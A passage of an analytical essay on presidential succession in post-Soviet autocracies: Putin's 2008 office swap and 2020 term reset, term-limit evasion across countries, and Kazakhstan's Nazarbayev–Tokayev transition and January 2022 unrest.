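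A challenger's chance of success depends mostly on how many others join him. Discontented ministers in Baku had nobody as popular as Yushchenko to rally others around, and in Ashgabat there was no time to find such a person. How soon an heir turns on his allies also matters, because an official who expects to keep his post for several years may prefer that to an immediate fight, even if he suspects that the new president will eventually remove him.

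Berdimuhamedow tried to make the bargain more credible by staying in politics when his son, Serdar, became president in 2022. According to Chatham House's *Turkmenistan’s dynastic transfer of power has a twist* (2022), he remained chairman of the upper chamber, which made him next in line if Serdar died, and this arrangement could reduce the risk of elites fighting over state assets. Ibragimova (2023) reports that a year later he had the system reformed again and the upper chamber abolished. According to AsiaNews (2026), he is still believed to make all the important decisions. While he does, the old networks can appeal to him if Serdar breaks the bargain, but Serdar has reason to resent the supervision.

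## Russia, 2007 to 2020: how Putin avoided becoming a lame duck

The constitution that had made Yeltsin a lame duck also required Putin to leave the presidency in 2008. It limited presidents to two consecutive four-year terms, and he had won his first in 2000. He served as prime minister from 2008 to 2012, then returned as president, and in 2020 he changed the constitution so that the terms he had already served no longer counted toward the limit. Security services fought each other in 2007 and large crowds protested in Moscow in 2011, but no large group of governors or magnates backed a rival.

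The term limit helped Putin because it barred only a third consecutive term, so he could leave office and legally return. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey such a limit because it leaves them the prospect of returning to power. The people around a president can see that prospect too. A governor risks more by abandoning a president who may be back in four years than one who is leaving for good.

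### An unclear succession, 2007 to 2008

Putin approached his term limit in good health and at the height of his popularity. He let people expect that he would give up the presidency, but did not make clear whether he would also give up power. The two obvious candidates to replace him were both first deputy prime ministers in 2007. Sergei Ivanov had worked in KGB foreign intelligence and had been defence minister for six years. Dmitry Medvedev was a lawyer with no background in the security services. In September Putin added to the uncertainty by choosing a third man, the little-known Viktor Zubkov, as prime minister.

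Polls throughout this period showed that much of the electorate would vote for whomever Putin endorsed. Hale argues that networks therefore had little reason to stir up popular opposition or call for more democracy, as they had in 1999. Instead, they competed to influence Putin's choice and to be well placed when he made it. Networks rooted in rival security services arrested each other's people and exposed each other's misdeeds in the press. In October 2007, for example, FSB officers arrested Aleksandr Bulbov, a general in the federal drug control service. His chief, Viktor Cherkesov, an old colleague of Putin's, responded with a newspaper article warning that nobody could win a war among the services. Cherkesov lost his post the following May.

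In December Putin endorsed Medvedev, who said the next day that he would make Putin prime minister. The Cipher Brief's *The Succession Question Haunting the Kremlin* suggests that Putin passed over Ivanov because he thought him too ambitious and hard to control. A ruler worried about the crown prince problem would make the same choice. Medvedev won the election in March 2008 with about 70 per cent of the vote, and Putin also became leader of United Russia, which held more than two-thirds of the seats in the Duma.

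This arrangement doesn't fit well with the idea that elites coordinate around the presidency. Medvedev now held the office and could legally dismiss Putin as prime minister, yet most networks continued to treat Putin as the chief patron instead of regrouping around Medvedev. They may have expected Putin to return, or noticed that Medvedev had no large network of his own. Either way, for four years elites' expectations about Putin mattered more than who held the presidency.

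Hale attributes the political "thaw" of Medvedev's presidency to uncertainty about where power would lie in future. Some elites, such as the magnate Mikhail Prokhorov, tentatively began to engage in opposition politics. But under Medvedev, even fewer parties could get on the ballot, and the presidential term was lengthened to six years, starting with the next president. Shaimiev, Rakhimov and Luzhkov, the regional leaders who had shown that they could organise a rival coalition when they joined Primakov in 1999, all left office in 2010, before the next succession.

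### The exchange of offices, 2011 to 2012

On 24 September 2011 Medvedev proposed to a United Russia congress that Putin should run for president again, and Putin offered to make Medvedev prime minister. Putin added that they had agreed on this years before. Elites now knew, more than five months before the election, who would hold power, and Medvedev had become the lame duck. Aleksei Kudrin, the finance minister, said publicly that he would not serve in a government led by Medvedev, and lost his job two days later.

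The announcement gave elites certainty but offended many voters, who learned that the two men had settled the presidency between themselves. Both leaders had been losing popularity since the 2008–09 financial crisis. Officials used fraud and crude pressure to raise United Russia's vote in the December 2011 Duma election. The party's official share still fell to 49 per cent, from 64 per cent in 2007, and evidence of the fraud led huge crowds to protest in Moscow and other cities.

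The government at first made concessions. State media let opposition figures appear as commentators and covered some of them neutrally. Officials put video cameras in nearly all polling stations for the presidential election. They made it easier to register a party and brought back direct elections for governors, though with restrictions on who could stand. Putin won in March 2012 with about 64 per cent of the vote. Within months, parliament raised the fines for unauthorised protests and required politically active organisations with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents". The authorities also prosecuted selected opponents, and Putin's personal associates gained more control over the media. Prokhorov and others who had gone furthest towards the opposition came under pressure to show loyalty again, especially after the seizure of Crimea in 2014 raised Putin's ratings again.

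Hale treats this opening as another effect of an approaching succession, since the exchange of offices had reopened the question of who would rule. But the announcement of the exchange had largely settled that question for elites, and the opening came more than two months later, after a fraudulent vote and large protests. Falling popularity explains the protests better. Hale himself notes that many protesters wanted a country without corruption or political manipulation, which had little to do with any network's ambitions.

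His theory better explains what elites did after the protests began. Kudrin spoke at a rally in December and Prokhorov ran for president, winning 8 per cent, but no governor put his political machine behind the protesters, and no national television channel campaigned for another candidate. In Ukraine in 2004, Yushchenko already had wealthy backers and a television station when the crowds gathered. In Russia, Putin was returning to the presidency rather than leaving it, and anyone who helped the protesters could expect to live under him for at least six years.

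The concessions ended when Putin's return was secure, which fits Hale's account of why politics opens and closes. But the protests were also shrinking by then, so the government may simply have stopped fearing them.

### The reset of 2020

Putin would reach his next term limit in 2024. Swapping offices again would have been harder, because he would have been 71 when he stepped down and 77 by the next scheduled presidential election. In January 2020 he proposed constitutional amendments. According to Chatham House's *The evidence suggests Putin is not grooming Alexei Dyumin as his successor* (2024), many people speculated that he meant to keep supervising the government from the State Council, an advisory body of senior officials and governors. Nursultan Nazarbayev was already trying something similar in Kazakhstan.

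A different solution appeared in March, when the amendments were changed to limit every president to two terms in total, not counting terms already served. This "zeroing out" let Putin run in 2024 and 2030, and so stay in office until 2036. The Constitutional Court approved it the same month, according to The Moscow Times' *‘We’ll See’: Putin Says He’s Open to Seeking Fifth Term* (2020). The pandemic delayed the national vote from April until the week ending 1 July. Officials reported that 78 per cent had voted in favour, while Golos, an independent monitoring group, reported unprecedented fraud (The Japan Times, 2020).

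On 21 June, shortly before the vote, Putin said on state television that without the change, the normal work of many parts of government would in about two years be "replaced by a search for a possible successor" (Reuters, *Former Kremlin insider recounts Putin's moves to retain power*, 2020). He said he knew this from personal experience, and added: "We must be working, not looking for successors."

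Putin is describing something close to Hale's mechanism, which had helped him in 1999 and which he had managed in 2007. He is also unusually specific about timing. His term ran until May 2024, so he expected officials to start looking elsewhere about two years before he left. Hale gives no such figure. Poroshenko and Saakashvili abandoned their presidents more than two years before those presidents left office. If Putin's estimate is right, that was too early for the approaching departures to fully explain their decisions.

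Meduza's *‘The president is happy with the system in place’* (2020) records journalists questioning Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, the next day. One asked whether the Kremlin could name the officials who would stop working. Peskov joked that it could but wouldn't, then said the problem was "the general mood" rather than particular people. Another asked why officials who served the state, whoever was president, would look for a successor. Peskov said that not everybody would, and eventually offered to explain separately. Peskov's appeal to a general mood is consistent with a coordination problem among officials, including loyal ones.

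The remark is limited evidence. Putin was campaigning for the amendment, and keeping the government working was a more attractive reason to give than wanting to stay in power. He also described only what he thought officials would do, which doesn't show that they would have done it. But his choice of argument is still revealing, because he could have relied entirely on foreign threats or his own achievements.

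Several analysts thought the message was for Putin's own officials. Stanovaya (2020) wrote in *The Taming of the Elite*, on the final day of voting, that the plebiscite in effect banned Putin's associates from looking for a successor and from discussing their own future. *Putin Clearly Fears He's Becoming a Lame Duck, Mironov Says* (Goble, 2020) summarises the scholar Maksim Mironov's view that Putin already felt himself becoming a lame duck and wanted to stop others from noticing. Putin had some reason to worry, since his Levada Center approval rating had fallen to 59 per cent that spring, its lowest since he became president.

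But he said in the same interview that he had not decided whether to run, as CGTN's *Putin not ruling out running for another presidential term* (2020) reported. Russia Matters' *Russia's Constitutional Amendments Keep Several Futures Open for Putin* points out that he could also use the option of staying longer to hand over power without first becoming a lame duck. As long as he was free to run, nobody could safely assume that he was leaving, and he could announce his departure when his rivals were unprepared.

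### What each method does to expectations

| | What elites could expect | Putin's popularity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008: unclear succession, then a move to prime minister | Putin would choose the next president and might keep power himself | At its height | Fighting among security services, and doubt about who was in charge |
| 2011–2012: exchange of offices | Putin would be president again within months | Weakening | Mass protests and temporary concessions |
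| 2020: reset of terms | Putin might stay until 2036 | At a low point | No heir, and no known date for a succession |

A leader whose endorsement is valuable can keep elites close by not revealing whom he will back as his successor, because each network hopes to supply the candidate or at least influence the choice. An unpopular president gains much less from this, since his allies can do better by finding a popular candidate themselves. The tactic also becomes less effective over time. Putin had to name somebody before the election, and competing networks had months to damage one another before he did.

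A simple calculation shows why the reset is more powerful. Consider a governor in mid-2022, when Putin's term had two years left. The number of years in which Putin can be expected to reward or punish him is roughly:

years left in the term + chance that Putin stays × further years allowed

If the governor is sure that Putin will leave in 2024, he expects two more years of Putin in office. The amendment allowed another twelve. If the governor thinks there is an even chance that Putin will serve all twelve, he expects 2 + 0.5 × 12, or eight years. Even a one-in-four chance gives five. The amendment therefore affects his calculations without Putin promising to stay. Because the amendment was public, he also knows that every other governor has made much the same calculation.

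This calculation leaves out illness and death. Suppose instead that Putin is certain to seek both extra terms and to win them, but that in each year there is a probability h that he dies or becomes too ill to rule. The expected number of complete years he will serve out of the fourteen is:

(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)¹⁴

This comes to 9.7 years if h is 5 per cent and 6.9 years if it is 10 per cent. The real risk also rises with age, so the later years count for even less. Changing the constitutional limit on a president's time in office does not change h. If the president collapsed in public, everyone's estimate of h could rise at once, and elites would then have to coordinate without an election date to guide them or an agreed candidate.

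Kolesnikov (2020), in *The Caudillo of the Kremlin*, considers this the main weakness of the reset. He compares Putin with the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco, who at least had Juan Carlos as a successor. The comparison is a little harsh on Putin as a tactician, because naming an heir would have exposed him to the crown prince problem. The absence of an heir does not always lead to a fight, as Turkmenistan shows, but Russia's leading networks are richer, larger and more numerous than Niyazov's officials were.

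### How often presidents evade term limits

Putin's methods are common. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) collected every case from 2000 to August 2018 in which a president's last permitted term was due to expire. They found 234 cases in 106 countries, and used news reports and scholarship on each country to identify sixty attempts at evasion. They counted an attempt only if the president took a formal or concrete step, such as proposing an amendment or going to court, and excluded idle remarks about staying on.

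| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president hopes to control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

Versteeg and colleagues say that about a third of presidents who reached their term limit tried to stay, or about half outside the strongest democracies. Sixty attempts out of 234 would be only 26 per cent, so the one-third figure presumably excludes presidents who left office before reaching the limit. If half of the presidents who reach the limit outside the strongest democracies try to stay and two-thirds of those succeed, about one in three stays, so elites there would be unwise to treat a term limit alone as proof that a president will leave. This may be why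 it mattered that Yeltsin and Shevardnadze said they would go, and why so few people believed Akayev when he said the same.

None of the sixty presidents openly ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues explain that a term limit is an unusually clear rule, so opponents can easily rally against a violation. Anyone can count the years a president has served, while censorship can be hard to prove. Even Xi Jinping, whom they thought unlikely to meet any resistance, had China's constitution amended in 2018.

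The success rate of one in three for chosen successors makes the Medvedev arrangement look exceptional, although the rate is very uncertain because the table has only six attempts. Kenya's 2002 election is an example of a failed handover. President Daniel arap Moi, who was unpopular and could not extend his time in office, picked the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta, whom he thought he could guide. He passed over more senior figures in the ruling party. They left, formed a new party and joined the opposition behind Mwai Kibaki, who won. Hale would expect this result when a departing president is unpopular and other networks resent his heir. Putin was popular in 2008 and stayed in government himself, so his associates had less reason to leave and more to fear if they did.

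The other success rates may also mislead, since presidents choose the method that looks most likely to work, and some never try because they expect to fail. Versteeg and colleagues also count Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal as a success because a court let him run again in 2012, although his opponents then united behind Macky Sall and beat him. Widespread popular resistance stopped most of the failed attempts. Courts helped in about 30 per cent of the successful evasions and stopped only one attempt, in Colombia. The study does not measure when elites changed sides, so it cannot directly test Hale's theory.

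More recent counts suggest that evasion of term limits remains frequent. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) found that leaders in fourteen African countries had evaded limits and stayed beyond two terms. Compliance in Africa improved between 2000 and 2015 but then declined. Grothe and Vaughan (2026), in the Freedom House report *Overstaying Their Welcome*, identify at least 36 countries where the current head of state has changed the rules or benefited from a change. More than 85 per cent of these presidents govern countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". The list includes only sitting leaders, so it can't show how often attempts fail.

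Two recent attempts to extend a presidency failed. In Senegal, the Constitutional Council stopped Sall, by then president himself, from delaying the 2024 election, an exception to the earlier finding about courts. In Indonesia, power brokers inside the ruling coalition blocked a third term for Joko Widodo. A leader who does win another term can still be overthrown. Alpha Condé of Guinea used a new constitution to win a third term in 2020, and soldiers removed him the next year.

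### The succession in late 2026

Putin turned 74 in October 2026 and has given no sign that he intends to leave. In *War in Ukraine Has Sparked a New Race to Succeed Putin*, Pertsev wrote that competition to succeed him resumed after the 2022 invasion, even though his term count had been reset. Putin had predicted a search for a successor in that same year if the amendment failed. But competing to succeed Putin is different from deserting him. When Yevgeny Prigozhin led his Wagner mercenaries towards Moscow in June 2023, no governor or minister publicly joined him.

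Putin's public comments leave the succession open. In May 2025, he said he was "constantly" thinking about a successor and would prefer several candidates so that people had a choice, according to Free Russia Forum's *Putin revealed that he is preparing a successor* (2025). A Lithuanian news report of October 2026, 15min's *Į pensiją Putinas neis*, repeats a claim that he has chosen thirteen trusted people to share the running of the state instead of a single heir. Outsiders have no good way to check this claim.

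Leading families have meanwhile tried to get their sons into top posts. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Kdo jednou převezme Putinovo Rusko?*, a Czech summary of Washington Post reporting, Nikolai Patrushev, a former head of the FSB, lobbied in 2024 for his son Dmitry to become prime minister, but Putin made Dmitry a deputy prime minister instead. Yury Kovalchuk, a magnate close to Putin, wanted his son Boris to run one of the giant state energy companies, but Putin put Boris in charge of the Accounts Chamber, which audits state spending.

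Julian Waller, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the elite's age is as serious a problem as the president's. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Fakti.bg's *Russia Trapped by Putin's Immortal Regime* reproduces in part, he argues that many of the men close enough to influence the choice of the next leader are about as old as Putin. They have kept younger officials out of the highest posts, so few of those officials have been able to earn the trust of other powerful figures. United Russia can't help because it wasn't designed to choose a leader. Waller expects a small inner circle to choose one, as happened after Stalin's death, but its members would be considerably older than Stalin's heirs and perhaps less able to control a contest. Analysts at the American research organisation RAND warn that the struggle could be surprising, drawn out and violent, according to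 e15's *Putinův nástupce není jasný*.

The law provides a temporary focal point. Russia has no vice-president, so if the presidency falls vacant, the prime minister becomes acting president until an election within three months. Putin first took over from Yeltsin this way. The current prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, has held the post since 2020, but the security elite still regards him as an outsider. A government reshuffle in November 2026 sharply weakened him. Most commentators saw it as a way to give the Kremlin more freedom to pay for the war in Ukraine, while Petrov (2026), in *There's a New Generation Rising in the Kremlin*, took it as a sign that a younger generation is moving up.

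## Kazakhstan, 2019 to 2022: a retired ruler loses the networks he kept

Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned the presidency of Kazakhstan in March 2019 after ruling for three decades. Putin had kept his allies during his years as prime minister partly because they could expect him to become president again, but Nazarbayev was 78, and few people can have expected him to return. He relied instead on posts and legal privileges that belonged to him personally, most of them for life. He remained the most powerful man in the country for a time, but within four years he had lost all of these posts and privileges.

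### A retirement with lifetime posts

Nazarbayev first considered keeping the presidency in the family. Silvan (2020), in *Managed leadership succession in Kazakhstan*, writes that in the 2000s people discussed two of Nazarbayev's daughters and their husbands as possible successors. Rakhat Aliyev, the husband of the eldest daughter, Dariga, fell from favour, faced charges of corruption and murder, and sought asylum in Austria. Some analysts think Nazarbayev then preferred Timur Kulibayev, an oil magnate married to his second daughter, Dinara, but changed his mind after sixteen protesting oil workers died in the town of Zhanaozen in 2011.

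In neighbouring Uzbekistan, Islam Karimov died in office in 2016 without naming an heir, and within two years his widow and both daughters faced a corruption case. Nazarbayev wanted to choose his successor and then supervise him. According to Silvan, he prepared for this by weakening the presidency while strengthening his own position outside it. Constitutional amendments in 2017 gave ministers and parliament more say over the economy and social policy, and a series of laws gave Nazarbayev positions in all three branches of government.

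| Post or privilege | What it gave Nazarbayev | How he lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the Security Council, for life | Oversight of defence and security and, from October 2019, a veto over senior appointments | Tokayev took over on 5 January 2022 |
| Chair of Nur Otan, the ruling party | Control of the party that dominated parliament | Tokayev took over on 28 January 2022 |
| Chair of the Assembly of Peoples, for life | Leadership of a body that represented ethnic groups | He handed it to Tokayev in April 2021 |
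| Seat on the Constitutional Council, for life | A say in rulings on the constitution | Amendments of June 2022 replaced the council with a court |
| Title of Elbasy, or leader of the nation | Immunity from prosecution for himself and his family | Voters removed it from the constitution in June 2022, and parliament repealed his remaining privileges in early 2023 |

Nazarbayev's heir was Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, a career diplomat who was next in line when Nazarbayev resigned because he chaired the Senate, the upper house of parliament. *Kazakstan*, a profile by the Institute for War and Peace Reporting, describes him as a bland technocrat whose name even close allies forgot. Putin once got it wrong at a meeting of allied leaders. Tokayev had little support of his own, which made him a safe choice for a ruler wary of the crown prince problem.

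Nazarbayev's relatives and allies stayed in place around the new president. Dariga took over the Senate, which put her next in line for the presidency. Karim Masimov, a former prime minister, ran the National Security Committee (KNB), Kazakhstan's successor to the Soviet KGB, and Nazarbayev's nephew Samat Abish was his first deputy. Kulibayev led the national business chamber. Nazarbayev had also chosen the new president's government. The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan’s New Cabinet Features Many of the Same Ministers* (2022) notes that he nominated Prime Minister Askar Mamin only weeks before resigning.

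In October 2019 Tokayev ordered a corruption investigation into a $1.5 billion light railway in the capital. The investigation threatened members of Nazarbayev's inner circle. The next day Tokayev signed a decree that required him to get Nazarbayev's consent before appointing regional governors and senior officials in the presidential administration, the KNB and the prosecutor general's office. Some analysts saw the decree as Nazarbayev's attempt to contain his successor.

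### Officials and businesses with two patrons

Elites had reason to stay on good terms with both Nazarbayev and Tokayev after Tokayev took office, even though Hale's theory treats the presidency as the natural focal point. An official who wanted to become a governor needed the approval of both men. Nazarbayev could block a promotion immediately, while Tokayev was thirteen years younger and likely to be giving out jobs for longer. A businessman who owed his fortune to Nazarbayev had good reason to stay close to his patron, but the railway investigation showed that doing so might not protect him forever.

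These incentives favour hedging over desertion. Kazakhstan had no election date by which networks had to choose between Nazarbayev and Tokayev, who belonged to the same party and did not criticise each other in public. Nobody knew when death or incapacity would end Nazarbayev's influence. Silvan warned in 2020 that the elite might shift its main allegiance to Tokayev while Nazarbayev was still alive, because the constitution gave the president so much power and Nazarbayev was old.

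There is little direct evidence of how officials dealt with this situation. The political analyst Urazgali Selteyev told CABAR, a Central Asian reporting service, that the need for Nazarbayev's approval had slowed the government's work and that groups within the elite had obstructed Tokayev's reforms. He denied that Kazakhstan had two rulers, but he said this after Tokayev had won, when it was convenient to describe Tokayev as having been in charge from the start.

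Power had begun to shift to Tokayev before the protests started. He removed Dariga from the Senate chair in May 2020. Nazarbayev gave him the chairmanship of the Assembly of Peoples the following April, and announced in November 2021 that he would also hand over leadership of the ruling party. But Nazarbayev still chaired the Security Council, and his allies still ran the KNB.

### January 2022

The protests began on 2 January in Zhanaozen. The government had lifted a price cap on liquefied petroleum gas, which many people there used to fuel their cars, and the price had roughly doubled overnight. Within two days demonstrations had spread to much of the country, and their demands had become political. Umarov (2026), in *Where Are President Tokayev’s Political Reforms Leading Kazakhstan?*, gives their main slogan as "get out, old man", a reference to Nazarbayev, who had not been president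 for almost three years.

On the evening of 4 January, police and protesters fought in Almaty, the largest city. On 5 January, armed men and rioters took over much of it. According to CACI Analyst, they set fire to government offices, attacked police, and looted weapons from a KNB building that had been left "virtually unguarded". Security staff at the airport reportedly left shortly before armed men arrived to seize it. In the provincial city of Taldykorgan, a crowd pulled down a statue of Nazarbayev.

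Tokayev dismissed the government that day and declared a state of emergency. By early afternoon he had announced on national television that he would respond to violence with "maximum toughness" and that Nazarbayev no longer chaired the Security Council. He also sacked Masimov. Lillis, writing during the crisis in *Kazakhstan explainer*, considered this far more important in the long run than the change of government. That night Tokayev asked for troops from the Collective Security Treaty Organisation, a Russian-led military alliance.

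The first foreign troops arrived on 6 January, and the KNB detained its former chief, Masimov, the same day. On 7 January Tokayev said he had ordered security forces to fire without warning. On 8 January the KNB announced that it was holding Masimov on suspicion of treason, and on 10 January Tokayev told the alliance's leaders that Kazakhstan had survived an attempted coup. On 11 January he told parliament that a class of very rich people had appeared thanks to Nazarbayev, and that they should now repay the nation. The alliance began to withdraw its troops on 13 January and finished within a week. The unrest left 238 people dead, according to the Associated Press's *Kazakhstan’s top court rules that President Tokayev can seek another term* (2026).

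Tokayev's television address showed every governor at the same moment which patron the others were likely to follow. Nazarbayev did not contradict it. His spokesman said on 9 January that Nazarbayev had given up the post voluntarily, but Nazarbayev himself did not appear until 18 January. Anyone tempted to hold out for him therefore heard nothing from him for almost two weeks.

Tokayev may have needed foreign soldiers because he doubted his own forces. Umarov and Gabuev (2022) wrote that month in *Kazakhstan After the Crisis* that he could not rely on the loyalty of the security services and had not yet surrounded himself with people he trusted. Only about 2,500 troops came, too few to control a country the size of Western Europe. But their arrival showed Kazakh officers that Russia was backing Tokayev, which made it riskier for them to wait and see who won.

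### What is known and disputed about a plot

Accounts of the unrest differ, but they agree that the protests began over a real grievance and were peaceful in many places, that some of the violence in Almaty was organised, and that the security services performed very badly. A court later sentenced Masimov to eighteen years in prison for treason and attempting a coup.

Tokayev described the unrest as a coup attempt by Nazarbayev loyalists, according to Reuters' *Kazakhstan's top court says president can seek another term*. A CACI Analyst article from April 2022 calls the conspiracy that officials blamed "nebulous" and notes that the authorities accused some security officials of fomenting the unrest and others only of negligence. Chatham House's *What chance for genuine change in Kazakhstan?* (2022) finds that the unrest involved peaceful protesters, looters, organised criminals and a power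 struggle within the elite, all at the same time. It casts doubt on whether a single explanation can cover them all and whether the government will disclose everything it knows.

Nazarbayev's associates could expect to lose their protection when he died, so if they wanted to replace Tokayev, they had a motive to act while Nazarbayev was still alive. The empty KNB building and airport are consistent with an order to let the rioters in, but also with guards who were afraid, or with commanders who did not know whether Tokayev or Masimov would be in charge the next day and thought it safest to do nothing. Masimov's conviction is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because the court tried him behind closed doors under the president who had accused him.

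It is also possible that nobody planned a coup and that Tokayev used the disorder to remove men who had constrained him. Both explanations may be partly true, since a few officials could have conspired and Tokayev could still have exaggerated their plot to justify a wider purge. Under either account, the main networks did not rally to Nazarbayev after Tokayev publicly took his most powerful post from him, which is what matters most for Hale's theory.

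### The family loses its posts

On 15 January two men who were married, or reportedly married, to Nazarbayev's daughters left their jobs running state oil and gas companies. Kulibayev gave up leadership of the business chamber two days later, and Tokayev dismissed Abish from the KNB. Nazarbayev finally spoke on 18 January, denying any struggle at the top and asking people to support Tokayev. *Elite fighting and the unrest in Kazakhstan* (Konarzewska, 2022) contrasts this denial with how quickly his relatives and associates were losing their positions. Tokayev had stripped part of the old elite of power and assets by late February, according to *In the aftermath of Elbasy* (Caspian Institute, 2022).

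Yet most of the family escaped serious punishment. Umarov reports that Nazarbayev still lives in Kazakhstan and that his daughters Dariga and Aliya and his sister Anipa have faced no criminal cases. The Kulibayevs kept their business but must now help pay for infrastructure in the regions where they operate. Abish received a suspended sentence, and another nephew, the businessman Kairat Satybaldy, left prison on parole. Kairat Boranbayev, a businessman close to the family, avoided prison by returning nearly 150 billion tenge, about $317 million, to the state budget. Masimov's eighteen-year sentence was by far the harshest punishment.

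These outcomes help explain why the old networks did not resist more strongly. A magnate who could keep most of his business by paying and staying quiet had little reason to risk a revolt. But in January 2022 the magnates could not have been sure that Tokayev would be lenient, and he may have been lenient because they surrendered. Umarov suggests another reason, that Tokayev treats Nazarbayev's legacy carefully so that his own successor will do the same for him. The country's main mosque was named after Nazarbayev in July 2026.

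The cabinet formed after the crisis contained many of the same ministers as before. Even the interior minister kept his job, although his ministry had almost lost control of Almaty. AsiaNews' *Tokaev and Astana's old style that won't change* quotes Luca Anceschi, a scholar of Central Asian politics, who sees no team clearly linked to Tokayev and notes that many sidelined members of the old guard later returned. As Hale would expect, they continued their careers under a new patron.

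### Tokayev's appointments before and after the crisis

*The Double Bind of Successors*, a conference paper presented in August 2026, looks for the change in the careers of regional governors, known as akims. Its dataset covers 173 governors appointed between 2013 and 2024, divided into three periods: Nazarbayev's last years as president, Tokayev's first years from 2019 to 2021, and the period after January 2022. The paper examines how a vulnerable new ruler balances the need for competent people to rebuild the administration with the need to displace powerful men who owe their positions to his predecessor.

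Tokayev seems to have changed how he chose governors in two stages. In his first years he appointed more governors with experience in the central administration. After January 2022 he still preferred central experience, but he relied much less on senior figures from Nazarbayev's time and appointed a younger cohort. This sequence fits the idea that Nazarbayev restrained him before the crisis. Both men could accept a competent administrator, but Nazarbayev would have vetoed an open purge of the old guard.

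The comparison is weaker than the paper's term "natural experiment" suggests. Nazarbayev's officials were growing older throughout the period, so some turnover would have happened anyway. The protests also gave Tokayev a reason to show the public new officials. From October 2019, Nazarbayev could also block the appointment of governors, so most appointments in the middle period reflect what he would accept as well as what Tokayev wanted.

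Other research finds more continuity. Silvan and Anceschi, in *Change for the sake of continuity?*, conclude that Tokayev managed the elite between 2019 and 2023 with much the same methods as Nazarbayev. Hazell (2025), in *Shuffling to Co-opt*, describes one of these methods using data on governors (akims) from 1997 to 2022. Kazakh presidents moved governors often, but a governor's performance did not predict when he would move. Hazell argues that rotation stopped governors from building local networks and opened posts to younger officials, while assuring most governors that they would stay in senior jobs. The arrival of younger governors is therefore not, by itself, proof of a break with the past. The findings of continuity and change are compatible if Tokayev kept the method and used it to promote different people.

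### Do living former leaders restrain their successors?

A study of autocracies between 1950 and 2019 examines whether retired rulers generally have the effect that Nazarbayev hoped for. It argues that a respected former leader can become a focal point for ministers and generals who would not dare to resist the incumbent alone.

To measure a leader's power, the researchers used Google's digital collection of books and other publications. For each year, they compared how many publications mentioned the incumbent with how many mentioned the most prominent living politician in the country who had never been its leader:

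power = log (publications naming the incumbent ÷ publications naming the other politician)

On average the incumbent appeared in about three times as many. A former leader's strength is his average score from his years in office, and it falls to zero when he dies.

Simply comparing countries with and without living former leaders would be misleading, because regimes in which rulers retire peacefully differ from others in many ways. The researchers therefore compared each incumbent with himself, before and after the death of his strongest predecessor. Their main sample covers 127 regimes in 101 countries and leaves out the founders of regimes, who had no predecessors. In simplified form, the equation is:

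incumbent's power this year = β × predecessor's strength + ρ × incumbent's power last year + leader effect + year effect + controls

The leader effect controls for whatever is permanent about each incumbent, such as his talent or how he came to office. The coefficient β is negative, meaning that a living predecessor of average strength reduces the incumbent's power, by about 17 per cent of a standard deviation in the same year. Since power in one year carries over into the next, the reduction grows to about 25 per cent over five years. The researchers roughly equate this to 0.7 fewer years in office and an annual coup risk 0.8 percentage points above the usual 5.2 per cent.

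Former leaders seem to exert this influence mainly through appointments. When the predecessor is one standard deviation stronger, the share of cabinet members whom the incumbent first brought into the cabinet is 6.6 points lower. Dead predecessors and former leaders from an earlier regime do not have a similar effect. Nazarbayev's veto of October 2019 also worked through appointments, though he put in writing what other retired rulers usually arrange informally.

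About 72 per cent of the deaths came from natural illness, so the incumbent probably did not cause most of them. The measure of power is more open to doubt, because a leader can be prominent in American university libraries without controlling his own generals. The study shows that incumbents gain power after their predecessors die, but it does not measure whether elites gather around a former leader. A retired ruler could restrain his successor because he had filled the ministries with friends, even if nobody used him as a focal point.

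Former rulers restrain their successors most in regimes built on a ruling party, less in military regimes, and hardly at all in personalist ones. Nazarbayev's Kazakhstan had a ruling party, but Silvan describes it as a personalist regime. Going by these averages, Nazarbayev would have had little chance of restraining Tokayev for long. He did so for almost three years, then lost his hold while he was still alive. The study was based on the deaths of predecessors, so it was not designed to capture that outcome.

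### Tokayev's own term limit

In September 2022 parliament limited presidents to a single seven-year term. Tokayev won an early election that November, so his term was due to end in 2029. The new rule made him a potential lame duck from the first day of that term. He said in 2022 that he did not intend to reset his term.

On 15 March 2026 voters approved a new constitution, by more than 87 per cent according to official figures. That day, according to DW, Tokayev told reporters that the next presidential election would be in 2029. The constitution took effect on 1 July and kept the limit of one seven-year term. Six days later the Constitutional Court, answering a question from Tokayev, ruled that terms served under the old constitution do not count. The Insider's *Kazakhstan’s Constitutional Court allows Tokayev to “reset” presidential term* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that an official's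 next election "shall be regarded as the first". Tokayev can therefore run again and could stay until 2036. If he called an early election in 2027, a new term would end in 2034, but it would be clear sooner whether he is leaving.

Tokayev seems to prefer the uncertainty for now. Umarov argues that Nazarbayev lost control because he laid out his plan too early and in too much detail, and that Tokayev wants elites to believe for as long as possible that several outcomes remain open. Umarov also suspects that this ambiguity hides indecision. Tokayev was 73 when the court ruled, which limits how long anyone can expect him to be able to reward and punish.

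The new constitution also restored the office of vice-president. The vice-president takes over if the president leaves early (Ekovitrin, *Kazakistan'da Cumhurbaşkanı yardımcısı ve başbakan atandı*), so the office could become a focal point for the succession. Chatham House's *Kazakhstan referendum* (2026) suggested that Tokayev might step down and become vice-president under a successor, an arrangement that would resemble Nazarbayev's. On 31 August he instead gave the post to Yerlan Karin, a 49-year-old official who had helped design the reform.

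Analysts interviewed for Vedomosti's *V Kazakhstane proizoshli pervye posle reformy konstitutsii kadrovye naznacheniya* (2026) disagreed about what this meant. Stanislav Pritchin thought Karin had won the current round of a struggle within the elite, but that an early election with Tokayev as a candidate would make Karin's post less important. Aleksandr Knyazev considered Karin a trusted subordinate and thought it unhelpful to treat him as the heir, since Tokayev might run in 2029 and could be using appointments as a distraction.

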